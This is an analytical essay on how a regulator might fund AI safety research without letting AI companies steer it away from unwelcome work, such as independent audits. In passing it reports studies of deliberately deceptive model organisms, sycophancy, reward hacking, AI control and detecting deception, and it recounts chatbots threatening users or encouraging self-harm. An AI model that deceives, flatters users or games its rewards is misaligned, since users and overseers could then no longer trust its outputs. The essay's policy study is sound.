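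Levies can also pay for research that no single farmer would fund. Australian grain growers pay about 1% of the value of their crop to a corporation that funds research on problems such as plant disease and drought. The results help every grower, including those who would never have contributed voluntarily. Growers have little reason to avoid bad news from this research, because they want to know if their wheat is diseased.

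The Australian government matches the industry's research spending dollar for dollar, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. This is the closest case here to the regulator's $10 million pool, because a regulated industry's own payments determine how much public money its research receives. But the match depends on the industry's total spending, not on how many growers back a project, so growers gain nothing by using false identities.

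In 2011, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, concluded that the public was paying for a good deal of research that farmers had sound financial reasons to fund themselves. It also concluded that too little money went to research that crossed industries or mainly benefited people other than farmers, such as work on soil, water and the wider environment. The commission proposed halving the limit on matching funds and creating a separate public body for the neglected subjects. The government kept the existing match and did not create the new body.

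## Which alignment research would go short

Australia's Productivity Commission could review years of farm research to see which subjects the industry had neglected. No company-directed fund for AI safety has a record to review, but the proof behind quadratic funding predicts what such a fund would neglect. The research AI companies have published so far provides a rough check on that prediction.

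### How much the companies would give

If only the five AI companies contribute to a full QF round, they stop giving to a project when the next dollar of funding would be worth one dollar to them combined. If the companies together receive a share s of the value each project creates for society, that next dollar would be worth 1/s dollars to society, which is $2 if their share is 50% and $50 if it is 2%.

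As an example with invented numbers, suppose that funding a project with F dollars is worth W(F) = B × ln(1 + F) to society, where B is $100 million. The next dollar is then worth B/(1 + F), so the best total for society is about $100 million, but companies that get a share s of the value stop at about s × B. If they got half of the value, they would stop at about $50 million, and society would lose about $19 million of net benefit compared with the best total. If they got 2%, they would stop at about $2 million, and the loss would be about $293 million.

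A limited pool shrinks both totals but keeps the ratio between them. In this example, if the five companies benefit equally, they give $10 million to the first project and $400,000 to the second, whatever the match weight. The regulator's $10 million pool then splits 96% to 4%, and the projects end up with $19.6 million and just under $800,000. The two projects are equally valuable to society, so equal totals would have produced the most benefit.

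Some projects would get nothing. Buterin and colleagues show that the right amount of funding for a project is zero when its first dollar is worth no more than a dollar to all its beneficiaries combined. When only companies contribute, QF counts only the companies' benefit, so a project whose first dollar is worth $20 to society gets nothing unless the companies receive more than 5% of that benefit.

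The companies also give nothing to research that they expect to cost them money. A study might save the five companies $30 million in repairs but have a one-in-five chance of forcing a $200 million recall. They would lose $10 million on average, so they would not fund it even if it was worth billions to the public. One company might still expect to gain from a test that its rivals would fail, but quadratic funding (QF) adds no matching money to a project with only one donor.

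### What the prediction takes for granted

This argument assumes that companies give according to commercial value. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made a similar assumption in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* when they considered which safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reason to do. They looked at reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but they left out the values of staff and leaders because it was unclear which research those values would favour. They also thought the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose.

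This prediction depends heavily on leaving out the companies' values. If each of the five companies valued a dollar of benefit to outsiders at 2 cents, the $2 million project would get almost $12 million, while the $50 million project would get $55 million. A little goodwill increases funding most for the research that companies have the least commercial reason to support. The prediction is most reliable for research that would hurt the companies, because their goodwill would have to outweigh the loss before they gave anything.

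Liability and reputation can also give companies a stake in other people's safety. A company that expects to pay damages for an accident gains from research that prevents it. But Delaney and colleagues point out that studying a fault in its product may make a company more likely to be found negligent if the fault later causes harm. Similarly, a good safety record attracts customers and staff, but a failed test may drive them away. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a company to support general research on preventing accidents and avoid research on its own product.

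The prediction also assumes that nobody else fills the gap. Governments and charities could leave the subjects that companies favour to the matching fund and pay for the rest themselves. A narrow fund would then do little harm, and might even free up money for the other subjects. This works less well if the regulator pays for its pool by cutting ordinary research grants, or if outsiders can't do the neglected research without data that only the companies have.

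Finally, companies have to guess what research will be worth. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful and therefore much easier to sell. Anyone estimating the companies' share of its value beforehand would probably have guessed far too low. Mistakes like this make the prediction less reliable for any single project. They probably don't cancel out across projects, though, because companies can more easily see how research might improve next year's product than how it might prevent an accident in ten years.

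### Who benefits from each kind of research

The table applies the test to nine kinds of work, using only the companies' incentives.

| Kind of research | Would it go short? | Strength of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No | Strong |
| Interpretability | Probably not | Weak |
| Detection of deception | Depends on who uses the results | Unclear |
| Auditing without company help | Yes | Strong |
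| Harms after release | Yes, if they don't drive customers away | Weak |
| Interactions among many firms' systems | Somewhat | Weak |
| Theory with a distant payoff | Yes | Strong |
| Evidence for limits on development | Yes | Strong |
| AI welfare | Probably | Unclear |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. Companies have their own reasons to stop jailbreaks and other erratic behaviour. Microsoft's reputation suffered when the first version of Bing Chat adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users, and a hospital or carmaker won't buy a system that fails on unusual inputs. Companies may prefer to do the research on preventing these failures themselves, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. The matching fund might therefore attract few gifts for this research even though the research has enough money.

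Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Delaney and colleagues expect it to help companies recruit researchers and eventually design better models, although customers may hardly notice it. Companies might also worry that better tools would lead governments to demand explanations of how their models make decisions. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' sample, so the subject's popularity may largely reflect one company's preferences. QF would give Anthropic little matching money for interpretability unless other companies also contributed.

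Companies' incentive to fund research on deception depends largely on who uses the results. They gain from a detector that they can run privately, because customers don't want a model that lies to them, but they may lose if someone else uses the same detector to publish a ranking of their products. Delaney and colleagues also warn that companies have an incentive to design evaluations their models can pass, and that outside testers may make their own evaluations easier in order to win business. Deception research could then look well funded while the hardest tests received too little money.

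Auditing without company help is the least attractive research for AI companies to fund. An auditor might buy ordinary access to a model or ask users to donate their conversations. The company doesn't choose what the auditor tests, can't correct a mistake before publication, and may first hear about a fault from a journalist. Even a company that wants to know its model's faults has good reason to prefer an audit it can control.

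Harms after release range from invented facts to emotional dependence on a chatbot. Companies want to prevent invented facts because they annoy customers, but a chatbot that users find hard to put down may earn more because of the harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) discusses lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Companies hold the usage records needed to study such claims, but those records could also reveal bias or manipulation and expose the companies to lawsuits.

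A matching fund might support more research on how different companies' systems interact than the companies would alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to study such failures because blame is hard to assign. But companies also want their AI agents to work with other companies' agents, and QF adds up small benefits to several contributors. The fund would still tend to neglect cases where the companies or their customers gain at others' expense, such as pricing agents that learn to collude.

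Theory, such as attempts to define agency mathematically or to build systems that provably stay within certain limits, has the opposite problem, because its benefits may come long after the companies have paid. A company that discounts future benefits at 20% a year values a dollar ten years from now at 16 cents, while a public funder that uses 3% values it at 74 cents. Rivals could also use the published results without paying.

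The companies would have even less reason to pay for evidence that might justify limits on AI development. For example, a team might test whether any known method could keep a much more capable model under control. If none could, governments might delay all five companies' next products. A company with a large lead might welcome rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, but the others would be unlikely to join it.

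AI welfare research concerns whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally and how people should treat them if they do. AI systems can't contribute to a matching fund, so quadratic funding would count their interests only if a contributor cared about them. A finding that they could suffer might also lead to restrictions on how companies train and use them. Anthropic has nevertheless started its own research on the subject. It is unclear whether this research would go short, partly because nobody knows how much it would benefit AI systems.

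### What the companies have published

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on the safe development of AI that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large online collection of papers. They then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one category, even if it fitted several.

Two categories made up most of the sample, with 31 papers on better ways to train models with human feedback and 19 on interpretability. Ten papers dealt with robustness, including resistance to attack, and nine with safety evaluations. Only three each dealt with power-seeking and honesty, and two each with unlearning dangerous knowledge and with new designs meant to be safe from the start. One studied "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous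 in order to experiment on them. None was mainly about interactions among AI systems or about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

This seems to support the prediction, since the largest category was also the most useful for selling chatbots. But published papers can't show how the companies divide all their research, because a company may keep useful work secret from rivals or hide a defence from attackers. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* also missed relevant DeepMind work on cooperation between AI agents, and a reader on the forum LessWrong listed further DeepMind papers that it had left out. With only 80 papers in the sample, a few omissions could change the smaller categories a good deal.

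Delaney and colleagues also expected model organisms, interactions among AI systems and new safe designs to remain unattractive to companies. They thought companies might take up research on AI control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and this seems to have happened. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed the approach, and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has since endorsed it. So companies may have published nothing on a subject because it is new rather than because they want to avoid it.

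Strauss and colleagues compared 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, by authors at five large AI companies and six American universities. A language model identified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The team searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with risks in actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, after an adjustment for authors who worked elsewhere.

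That gap is small, and universities neglected these subjects too. The separate counts show larger differences. About 16 in every 1,000 company papers mentioned hallucinations or other errors, twice the rate for universities. About five in 1,000 mentioned misinformation or related abuses such as spam, a third of the universities' rate. One would expect this if companies care more about mistakes that lose customers than about harm to other people.

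Other counts don't fit so well. Companies and universities published at about the same rate on auditing, disclosure and standards, and on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. The auditing count includes papers about documents that companies write on their own models, so we can't tell from it whether companies support outside audits. No company paper on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI, but no university paper did either. All these counts are rough. A paper that uses the word "clinician" may have nothing to do with safety, and Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers as safety research.

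It is also hard to tell why companies chose these subjects. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), a later peer-reviewed version, blames both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk for drawing attention away from models already in use. Staff who worry that AI could kill everyone might well study training methods rather than misleading medical advice, even if their employer had no commercial interest in either. Companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities.

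### Whether other researchers choose differently

If company incentives cause the gaps, we would expect researchers elsewhere to choose rather different subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* offers a way to check this, as it covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, apart from one conference that had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety research and sorted these by subject. At most about a tenth of the safety papers had a known author from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

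The table compares these papers with the sample that Delaney and colleagues collected. The categories match only roughly.

| Subject | Three companies, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to attack | 13% | 13% |
| New safe designs or theory of agents | 3% | 1% |
| Interactions among AI systems | 0% | 2% |
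| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The companies did more work on training, as its commercial value would suggest, but the two columns are otherwise surprisingly similar. Theory made up an even smaller share of the wider field's papers, and only two of the 2,328 conference papers were about AI welfare. Company incentives can't be the only reason these subjects are rare.

This comparison may understate the companies' influence, though. Researchers at universities often want jobs at AI companies, use their models and build on their papers. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations. If companies helped decide what everyone else studies, that would also make the two columns look alike. Some safety research is also hard to find at the conferences because it often appears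 in workshops, reports or blog posts.

A charity's funding priorities are less likely to reflect what companies can sell. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, eight of which the charity (now called Coefficient Giving) marked as favourites. Its list overlaps somewhat with the companies' interests, including jailbreaks and practical uses of interpretability. But the charity also favoured control, tests of whether safety training can remove hidden bad behaviour, and experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals. The companies had published almost nothing on these three subjects in the earlier sample.

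Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for more speculative work, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, conceptual research on AI risk and new model designs that are easier to understand. Its list had no area for AI welfare, harms after release or independent audits of companies. It did ask separately for proposals on AI governance and on testing models' abilities, so these omissions don't mean that it opposed such work. It also admitted that the list was biased towards areas its staff knew well.

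So replacing five companies with one charity would probably benefit research on control and deception more than theory. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by a fund that supports researchers outside the companies, argues that companies largely neglect alignment theory, resistance to attack and interpretability work on small models. The claim about theory fits the evidence, but the claim about resistance to attack is hard to reconcile with the 13% of company papers on robustness. The fund was also arguing for donations to itself.

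### Bad news from the companies themselves

Companies do, to some extent, pay for research that makes them look bad, which is some evidence against the theory. Anthropic pioneered research on model organisms, although Delaney and colleagues could find little commercial reason for it. One of the best-known studies found that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. This result was awkward for a company that relies on safety training, and it could have strengthened the case for regulation.

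Anthropic has also published research on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. Microsoft has published lessons from its attempts to make 100 of its own generative AI products misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic described how people used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and a network of fake political accounts. These publications contradict the simple claim that companies avoid studying their own failings.

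Some of these cases are stronger evidence against the theory than others. In a report on fraud, most of the blame falls on the fraudsters, and Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures concentrate on malicious users and say little about harm from profitable everyday use. The model organisms were deceptive by design, so they didn't reveal a fault in a product on sale. Sycophancy is stronger counter-evidence because ordinary customers encounter it, and a company could make its product more pleasant by not fixing it.

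Publishing bad news may also serve a company's interests. It can attract researchers who want to work somewhere honest, and the company's rivals gain little from the news if they all share the fault. The company usually learns of the problem first, so it can announce a partial solution at the same time. It has less control over research supported by a matching fund. An outside team that receives $1 million from the company might find something worse than the company expected and publish it at an awkward moment.

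These examples therefore count most against the prediction for detection of deception, which is one reason to call that prediction unclear, and least against the prediction for auditing without company help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), a January count of company publications, gives a reason for caution about both judgments. It reports hearing from safety researchers at DeepMind that they found it relatively hard to get resources or permission to publish. If that is typical, the published bad news is only a selection of what company researchers have found.

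Companies also differ a lot in how they handle safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The companies directing a matching fund wouldn't necessarily be the ones most willing to examine themselves.

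QF would weaken the influence of a safety-minded minority of companies. If all five companies give $1 million each to a project, each dollar is matched with $4 of raw subsidy, but if only two give that amount, the match falls to $1. Two companies with unusually public-spirited staff could keep critical research funded, but they would pay a much larger share of the total than if their rivals had joined in.

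### Underfunded, or just hard

A subject may also receive little money because nobody knows how to make progress on it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by asking experts two questions about each of 105 technical research areas, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years (also the size of the regulator's pool) would produce significant and measurable progress.

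Research on detecting deception and scheming scored very high, averaging 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, meaning how much progress the money could buy. Companies that declined to fund it could not easily justify that by its difficulty. The three main areas of research on interactions among AI systems scored between 4.4 and 4.6 for importance and around 4 for tractability. Conference papers on the subject are also rare, so everyone may be underfunding it, and a matching fund that added up its benefits to several companies could even help.

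Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its training rewards a different answer. This looks more like a hard problem, averaging 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. More money might still help, but $10 million probably wouldn't be enough. Access controls that protect AI systems from intruders had a larger gap, averaging 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Companies have their own strong reasons to solve that problem, so a lack of progress wouldn't be good evidence of bad incentives.

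Much of the theory ranked near the bottom. The experts thought, for example, that the mathematical study of how training procedures find their solutions was unlikely to reduce severe harm. Project A's attempt to make training more predictable partly belongs to this group. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow, is also about prediction, so the comparison isn't entirely unfavourable to project A. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no AI products to sell, had championed the mathematical study of agents but also moved away from it because it doubted that the work would produce results in time. The prediction that companies would spend little on theory is therefore well supported, but the case that they should spend much more is weak.

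These scores are only a rough guide. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and only four rated detection of deception. Participants chose which areas to rate and answered anonymously, so nobody could check whether they favoured their own field. A two-year limit also almost inherently puts theory at a disadvantage. Researchers who think today's methods will fail on much more capable systems would reasonably accept a lower chance of success to pursue a completely different approach.

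The survey excluded policy and the social effects of AI, so it doesn't cover evidence for limits on development, AI welfare or most harms after release. It also didn't cover audits done without company help. Two of the strongest predictions in the table concern these omitted topics. Difficulty seems unlikely to explain a shortage of outside audits, at least, because a team with ordinary customer access can already test a released model for many faults. Audits that need usage records are harder, partly because companies refuse to share those records.

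A regulator could have independent reviewers score every proposal on its importance and the team's chance of success before the companies saw the list. If the companies then gave generously to high-scoring work on training and nothing to equally high-scoring tests of their own products, the difficulty of the research couldn't explain the difference.

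## Fund designs that separate paying from choosing

Even if the regulator learned from independent scores that the companies were avoiding promising tests of their own products, project B would still have no money. Somebody other than the companies would have to control at least part of the pool. The table shows who would hold each kind of power under five such designs, and under a tax credit, which leaves the choice with each firm.

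| Design | Who pays | Who sets the themes | Who chooses projects | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy with an independent body | Firms, by law | The body | The body | Government |
| AI Assessment Fund | Firms, voluntarily | The administrator, with outside advice | The administrator | Each firm, for its own share |
| Mixed electorate | Taxpayers | The regulator | All contributors, with the firms counted as one | Government |
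| Reserved share | Taxpayers | The regulator | Firms for 60%, a panel for 40% | Government, or the firms for their 60% |
| Firms as advisers | Taxpayers | A panel | The panel | Government |
| Tax credit | Firms, with help from taxpayers | The tax authority, broadly | Each firm | Each firm |

How a fund raises its money is largely separate from how it chooses what to support. Any design the table lists as taxpayer-funded could be funded by a levy instead.

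### A levy that an independent body spends

Britain adopted this design for gambling research in April 2025. Before then, gambling companies had to contribute every year to research, education or treatment by paying one or more organisations in the field directly. They now pay a fixed-percentage levy to the Gambling Commission, and public bodies decide how to spend it. Online operators, for example, pay 1.1% of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is stakes minus winnings paid out. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. About a fifth goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder. UKRI doesn't allow companies that pay the levy to receive or host its awards.

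If AI companies paid a similar levy and had no say in the grants, they would gain nothing from false identities or agreements about gifts, because no gift would affect the allocation. Their shared dislike of project B couldn't directly reduce its funding either. Capture would still be possible, since the body might need the companies' advice or access to their models. The body would also learn less from the companies, because they would no longer back particular projects with their own money.

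New York has already passed a law that requires some AI companies to pay a charge, but the money funds oversight instead of research. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the charge applies from January 2027 to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. Each must pay a proportionate share of a new state office's running costs. The firm warns that the federal government may challenge the law.

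A national tax might be easier to pass than most AI laws, because the US Congress can approve major tax bills by a simple majority. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax on the AI sector would support oversight and shared research facilities more steadily than annual budgets do. They cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. But they point out that companies can lobby to weaken a tax while legislators are drafting it, and that the revenue needn't go to oversight unless the law reserves it for that purpose.

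### A pool that companies fill but cannot steer

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to pay outside experts who assess general-purpose AI models. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on developing such models. In 2025 they estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, so five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total.

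An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. After a set period it would move each assessor to a different company, because an assessor that works with one company for years may become reluctant to upset it. The drawback of rotation is that every new team has to learn how the company's systems work. The plan also includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

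This arrangement makes sybil contributions pointless and leaves companies no gifts to coordinate. However, the plan relies on companies to join voluntarily, so they could agree to leave together. Even without an agreement, each could decide that a fund that kept hiring harsh assessors wasn't worth the money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. They cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund, which lasted less than two years, as a model for the administrator.

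*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing these weaknesses by law. Companies would have to pay in advance, and neither they nor the evaluators would help govern the fund's administrator. Koivula and Tlaie, by contrast, want the administrator to take advice from industry as well as civil society. Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation, so their field would benefit from a compulsory fund. But their worry about companies choosing their own examiners has a good precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency.

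The White House's plan for company-hired auditors has the same flaw and, as Stan points out, sets no deadline for the auditors' work.

An assessment fund would suit project B but do little for theory. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for open grants to develop better testing methods, which is closer to research than assessment is.

Compulsory insurance could create a pool with different incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a mutual insurer that AI companies would jointly own and be required to join, which would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. Because the insurer would have to pay for accidents, it would have a reason to look for dangerous faults, including those a company would rather not find in its own product, but less reason to publish them. The paper also describes insurers as unlikely to fund speculative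 new ways of building AI that are unrelated to existing products, so a mutual probably wouldn't fund theoretical research either.

### Counting the firms as one contributor

The regulator could instead keep quadratic funding, open it to everyone, and treat the five firms as a single contributor by adding up their gifts to a project before taking the square root. B's donors would still count as individuals, so the regulator wouldn't have to sort them into groups as CO-QF requires.

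In the two-project example, the firms' $5 million would count as one gift to A and attract no match, so B would get the whole pool. A would need only a little support from outside the industry to attract a match, so the rule is less harsh than it looks. If 100 independent donors gave A $100 each, it would receive about $518,000 from the pool, compared with about $2.4 million if the firms counted separately. Those donors would attract only $98,000 without the firms, so the firms' money would still have some influence.

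This rule deals fairly well with agreements among the firms, because it treats them as if they had acted together. Their shared interest counts once instead of five times, and they gain nothing by giving through subsidiaries that the regulator recognises as theirs. The rule's weak point is where the boundary of the group is drawn. If 20 friendly contractors outside the group gave A $50,000 each, they would raise A's share of the pool from zero to 28%. The regulator's staff would have to decide whether those contractors belonged to the industry, and the firms would have a strong incentive to lobby the staff.

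The rule also discards some useful information, because the fund would treat five firms that each give $1 million to a project the same as one firm that gives $5 million. The five firms may have reached the same judgement separately, while the single firm may have a private reason. The fund would gain the views of people outside the industry, although Gitcoin's experience suggests that small donors mostly support work they have already heard of.

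### A share that the firms do not control

The regulator might want to keep the firms' expertise but limit the damage they can do. It could let only the firms steer most of the pool and reserve 40% for projects without firm support, which an independent panel would choose. In the two-project example, the money would then be divided as follows:

1. The reserve is 40% of $10 million, or $4 million, which leaves $6 million for the firms to steer.
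2. All five firms back A. It has a raw subsidy of $20 million and B has none, so A gets the entire $6 million.
3. B is the only project without firm support. If the panel approves it, B gets the $4 million reserve.

Including the original gifts, A ends up with $11 million and B with $4.1 million. Without the reserve, A would have received all $10 million of the pool and B would have received nothing. B gets much less than the $8.33 million that open quadratic funding gave it, but it no longer depends on the firms or on finding a thousand donors.

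Restricting the reserve to projects "without firm support" would let a firm block a project's funding with a token gift, though. If one firm gave B a single dollar, B would lose its $4 million from the reserve and get no match, because a lone gift attracts none. If all five firms gave B a dollar each, its share of the $6 million would be about $6. The regulator could prevent this by letting projects refuse gifts, or by opening the reserve to any project that received less than, say, $100,000 from the part the firms steer.

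Conversely, the firms could withhold support from a harmless project C that they liked, so that the panel would pay for it. If the panel split the reserve equally between B and C, B would get only $2 million. Firms also ignore plenty of proposals because the proposals are bad. The panel therefore needs its own reasons for choosing a project.

Italy's medicines agency avoided both tricks by reserving money for a particular subject. Since 2005 it has run a research programme funded by a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional spending, later raised by a further 2%. For three years it set aside part of the programme for rare diseases, where a drug has few buyers. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, followed 62 of these projects and found that 39 had published results by November 2015. They classed four as potential breakthroughs, based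 on the papers' own conclusions.

One of those four shows why it can matter who chooses the question. Researchers randomly assigned 251 patients with severe haemophilia to a clotting protein made either from donated blood plasma or by genetic engineering. Patients given the engineered version developed treatment-blocking antibodies at 1.87 times the rate of the others. The plasma version is also far cheaper. A company selling the engineered protein would have had little reason to pay for this comparison.

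The Italian levy didn't guarantee steady funding. The agency dropped the separate call for rare diseases after 2007, and in early 2016 the whole programme was on hold, partly because of scepticism about the quality of independent research. It later resumed. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* counts 282 studies from 2005 to 2018, about 40% of them on rare diseases or rare cancers.

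A reserve leaves all four failures possible in the part of the pool that firms steer. Firms could still use false identities or trade support there, but these tactics couldn't move more than 60% of the pool. The panel would also need protection from pressure. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar reserve for repeating and checking earlier assessments, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

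### Firms as advisers

Under the mildest of these designs, each firm would rank the shortlisted proposals and explain its reasons in writing. The regulator would publish the rankings, but an independent panel would choose the projects and wouldn't have to follow the firms' rankings. The Health Effects Institute similarly consults its sponsors about research needs but leaves the choice of studies to a separate committee.

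Fifty subsidiaries would help a firm no more than one, because the panel doesn't count votes. The firms could still agree to rank B last and present this as five separate opinions. The regulator could make that harder by collecting the rankings at the same time and asking about any discussions between firms. It would also have to publish the rankings under the firms' names instead of using a secret ballot, so that people could ask why all five ranked B last if independent reviewers had ranked it near the top.

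The panel would lose the information that comes from firms spending their own money, but written reasons would replace some of it. If a firm objects that B's test can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, B's team can reply before the panel decides, and anyone can check a few years later who was right.

The firms' rankings may affect which projects get funded even if they have no formal role in the decision. A panel that lacks expertise might fund whatever the firms rank highest. The regulator could check for this by looking at cases where the firms and the independent reviewers disagreed. If the panel sided with the firms nearly every time, the firms would in effect be choosing the projects.

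### Tax credits leave the choice with each firm

Governments could also subsidise safety research without setting up a fund. The *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give companies a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (apart from sensitive details) and maintain a published policy on how it manages risks as its models improve. The scheme would end after ten years.

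A credit of this kind would do little to reduce free-riding. In the earlier five-company example, it would cut the cost of a dollar of research to 75 cents and raise private giving from $1 million to about $1.8 million, still far below the $25 million that would be best for the companies.

The cost to taxpayers depends on what the credit covers. If a company raises its spending from $100 million to $110 million, a credit on the increase alone costs $2.5 million, while a credit on the full amount costs $27.5 million, nearly three times the extra spending. Requiring spending to rise every year also gives companies a reason to spread out a large project they could have finished sooner.

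Sybil contributions don't work against a tax credit, because splitting a payment among ten subsidiaries doesn't increase the total credit. Companies also don't need to collude, since each already chooses its own research. But because they choose, the credit doesn't stop them from acting on their shared interests. A company that expects to lose millions if project B finds a fault won't fund it, even at a 25% discount.

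The eight qualifying areas are also broad, and include aligning models with human values and improving how people work with AI. Much of that work makes a product easier to sell. Training models on people's ratings would presumably have qualified, although companies had strong commercial reasons to do it anyway. The tax authority, which would define the areas with advice from other agencies, could therefore become a target for lobbying. A credit does let companies use all their private knowledge when choosing research, and the duty to publish would share some of that knowledge. A credit would suit research that companies already want to do but can't fully profit from.

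### Objections to independent bodies

An independent body can also be captured, and Britain's gambling levy drew this complaint within months. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reported that academics and campaigners objected to the themes of UKRI's first call for proposals, which they thought focused too much on the weaknesses of individual gamblers and too little on the companies' products and advertising. Will Prochaska, who directs a campaign against gambling advertising, said the themes and conflict rules "could have been written by the gambling industry". The call also described partnerships outside universities as "essential" and listed industry among the possible partners.

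UKRI replied that it didn't require researchers to work with gambling companies, and that its programme would cover both individual and wider causes of harm. It revised the details of the call seven times in under two months. Nobody showed that the industry had influenced the themes. Critics could object because UKRI had published the themes before awarding the money. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* describes a centre that has since promised to involve people harmed by gambling in designing its studies. An AI fund could similarly give people affected by AI a role in setting its themes.

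Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly against putting one public body in charge. The body may defer to companies that know more than it does, and it may also face lobbying from other groups, including professions that AI threatens to replace. Ball was writing about regulators, but a research fund could face similar pressure. A doctors' association, for instance, might push harder for studies of medical errors by AI than for studies of deception by AI.

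Ball proposes that several private bodies compete under government supervision, with legal protection for companies that sign up. For a research fund, this would be risky if companies could choose which body received their money, because they might choose the least troublesome one. A regulator could get some of the benefit of competition by dividing a levy among two or three funds with separate boards and giving companies no say in the division. If one board refused project B, the project's team could apply to another.

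*The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that researchers outside the companies are freer to disagree with them, and that companies mostly fund established researchers instead of training new ones. Both points seem reasonable, but charities have blind spots too, and may keep funding research on the risks that worry their donors. Kalkar and colleagues criticize plans for independent evaluation for focusing on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglecting everyday harms from AI in use. A levy board might not do better, since it would probably draw its reviewers from the same small field.

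Excluding everyone with industry ties would make that field even smaller. In the gambling dispute, the anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy said that a five-year wait for researchers who had taken industry money was generally good practice. The psychologist John McAlaney replied that barring people funded by GambleAware, a charity that relied largely on gambling companies, would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain. But he hoped that public money would attract good researchers who had avoided the subject because of its reputation.

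AI has the same problem because many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. A research fund could use both, and could let shareholders explain technical points to the panel but not vote. It could also publish a short description of every rejected proposal, with the reviewers' scores, to help outsiders notice if the panel kept turning down tests of company products. Disclosure doesn't make anyone impartial, though, and it helps only if someone reads the records.

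Multi-year funding would reduce the threat of funders withdrawing. UKRI plans to spend an average of £20 million a year on gambling research from 2025 to 2030, so teams can begin long studies without immediately looking for their next sponsor. A voluntary fund could get similar protection from a trust. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta initially put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

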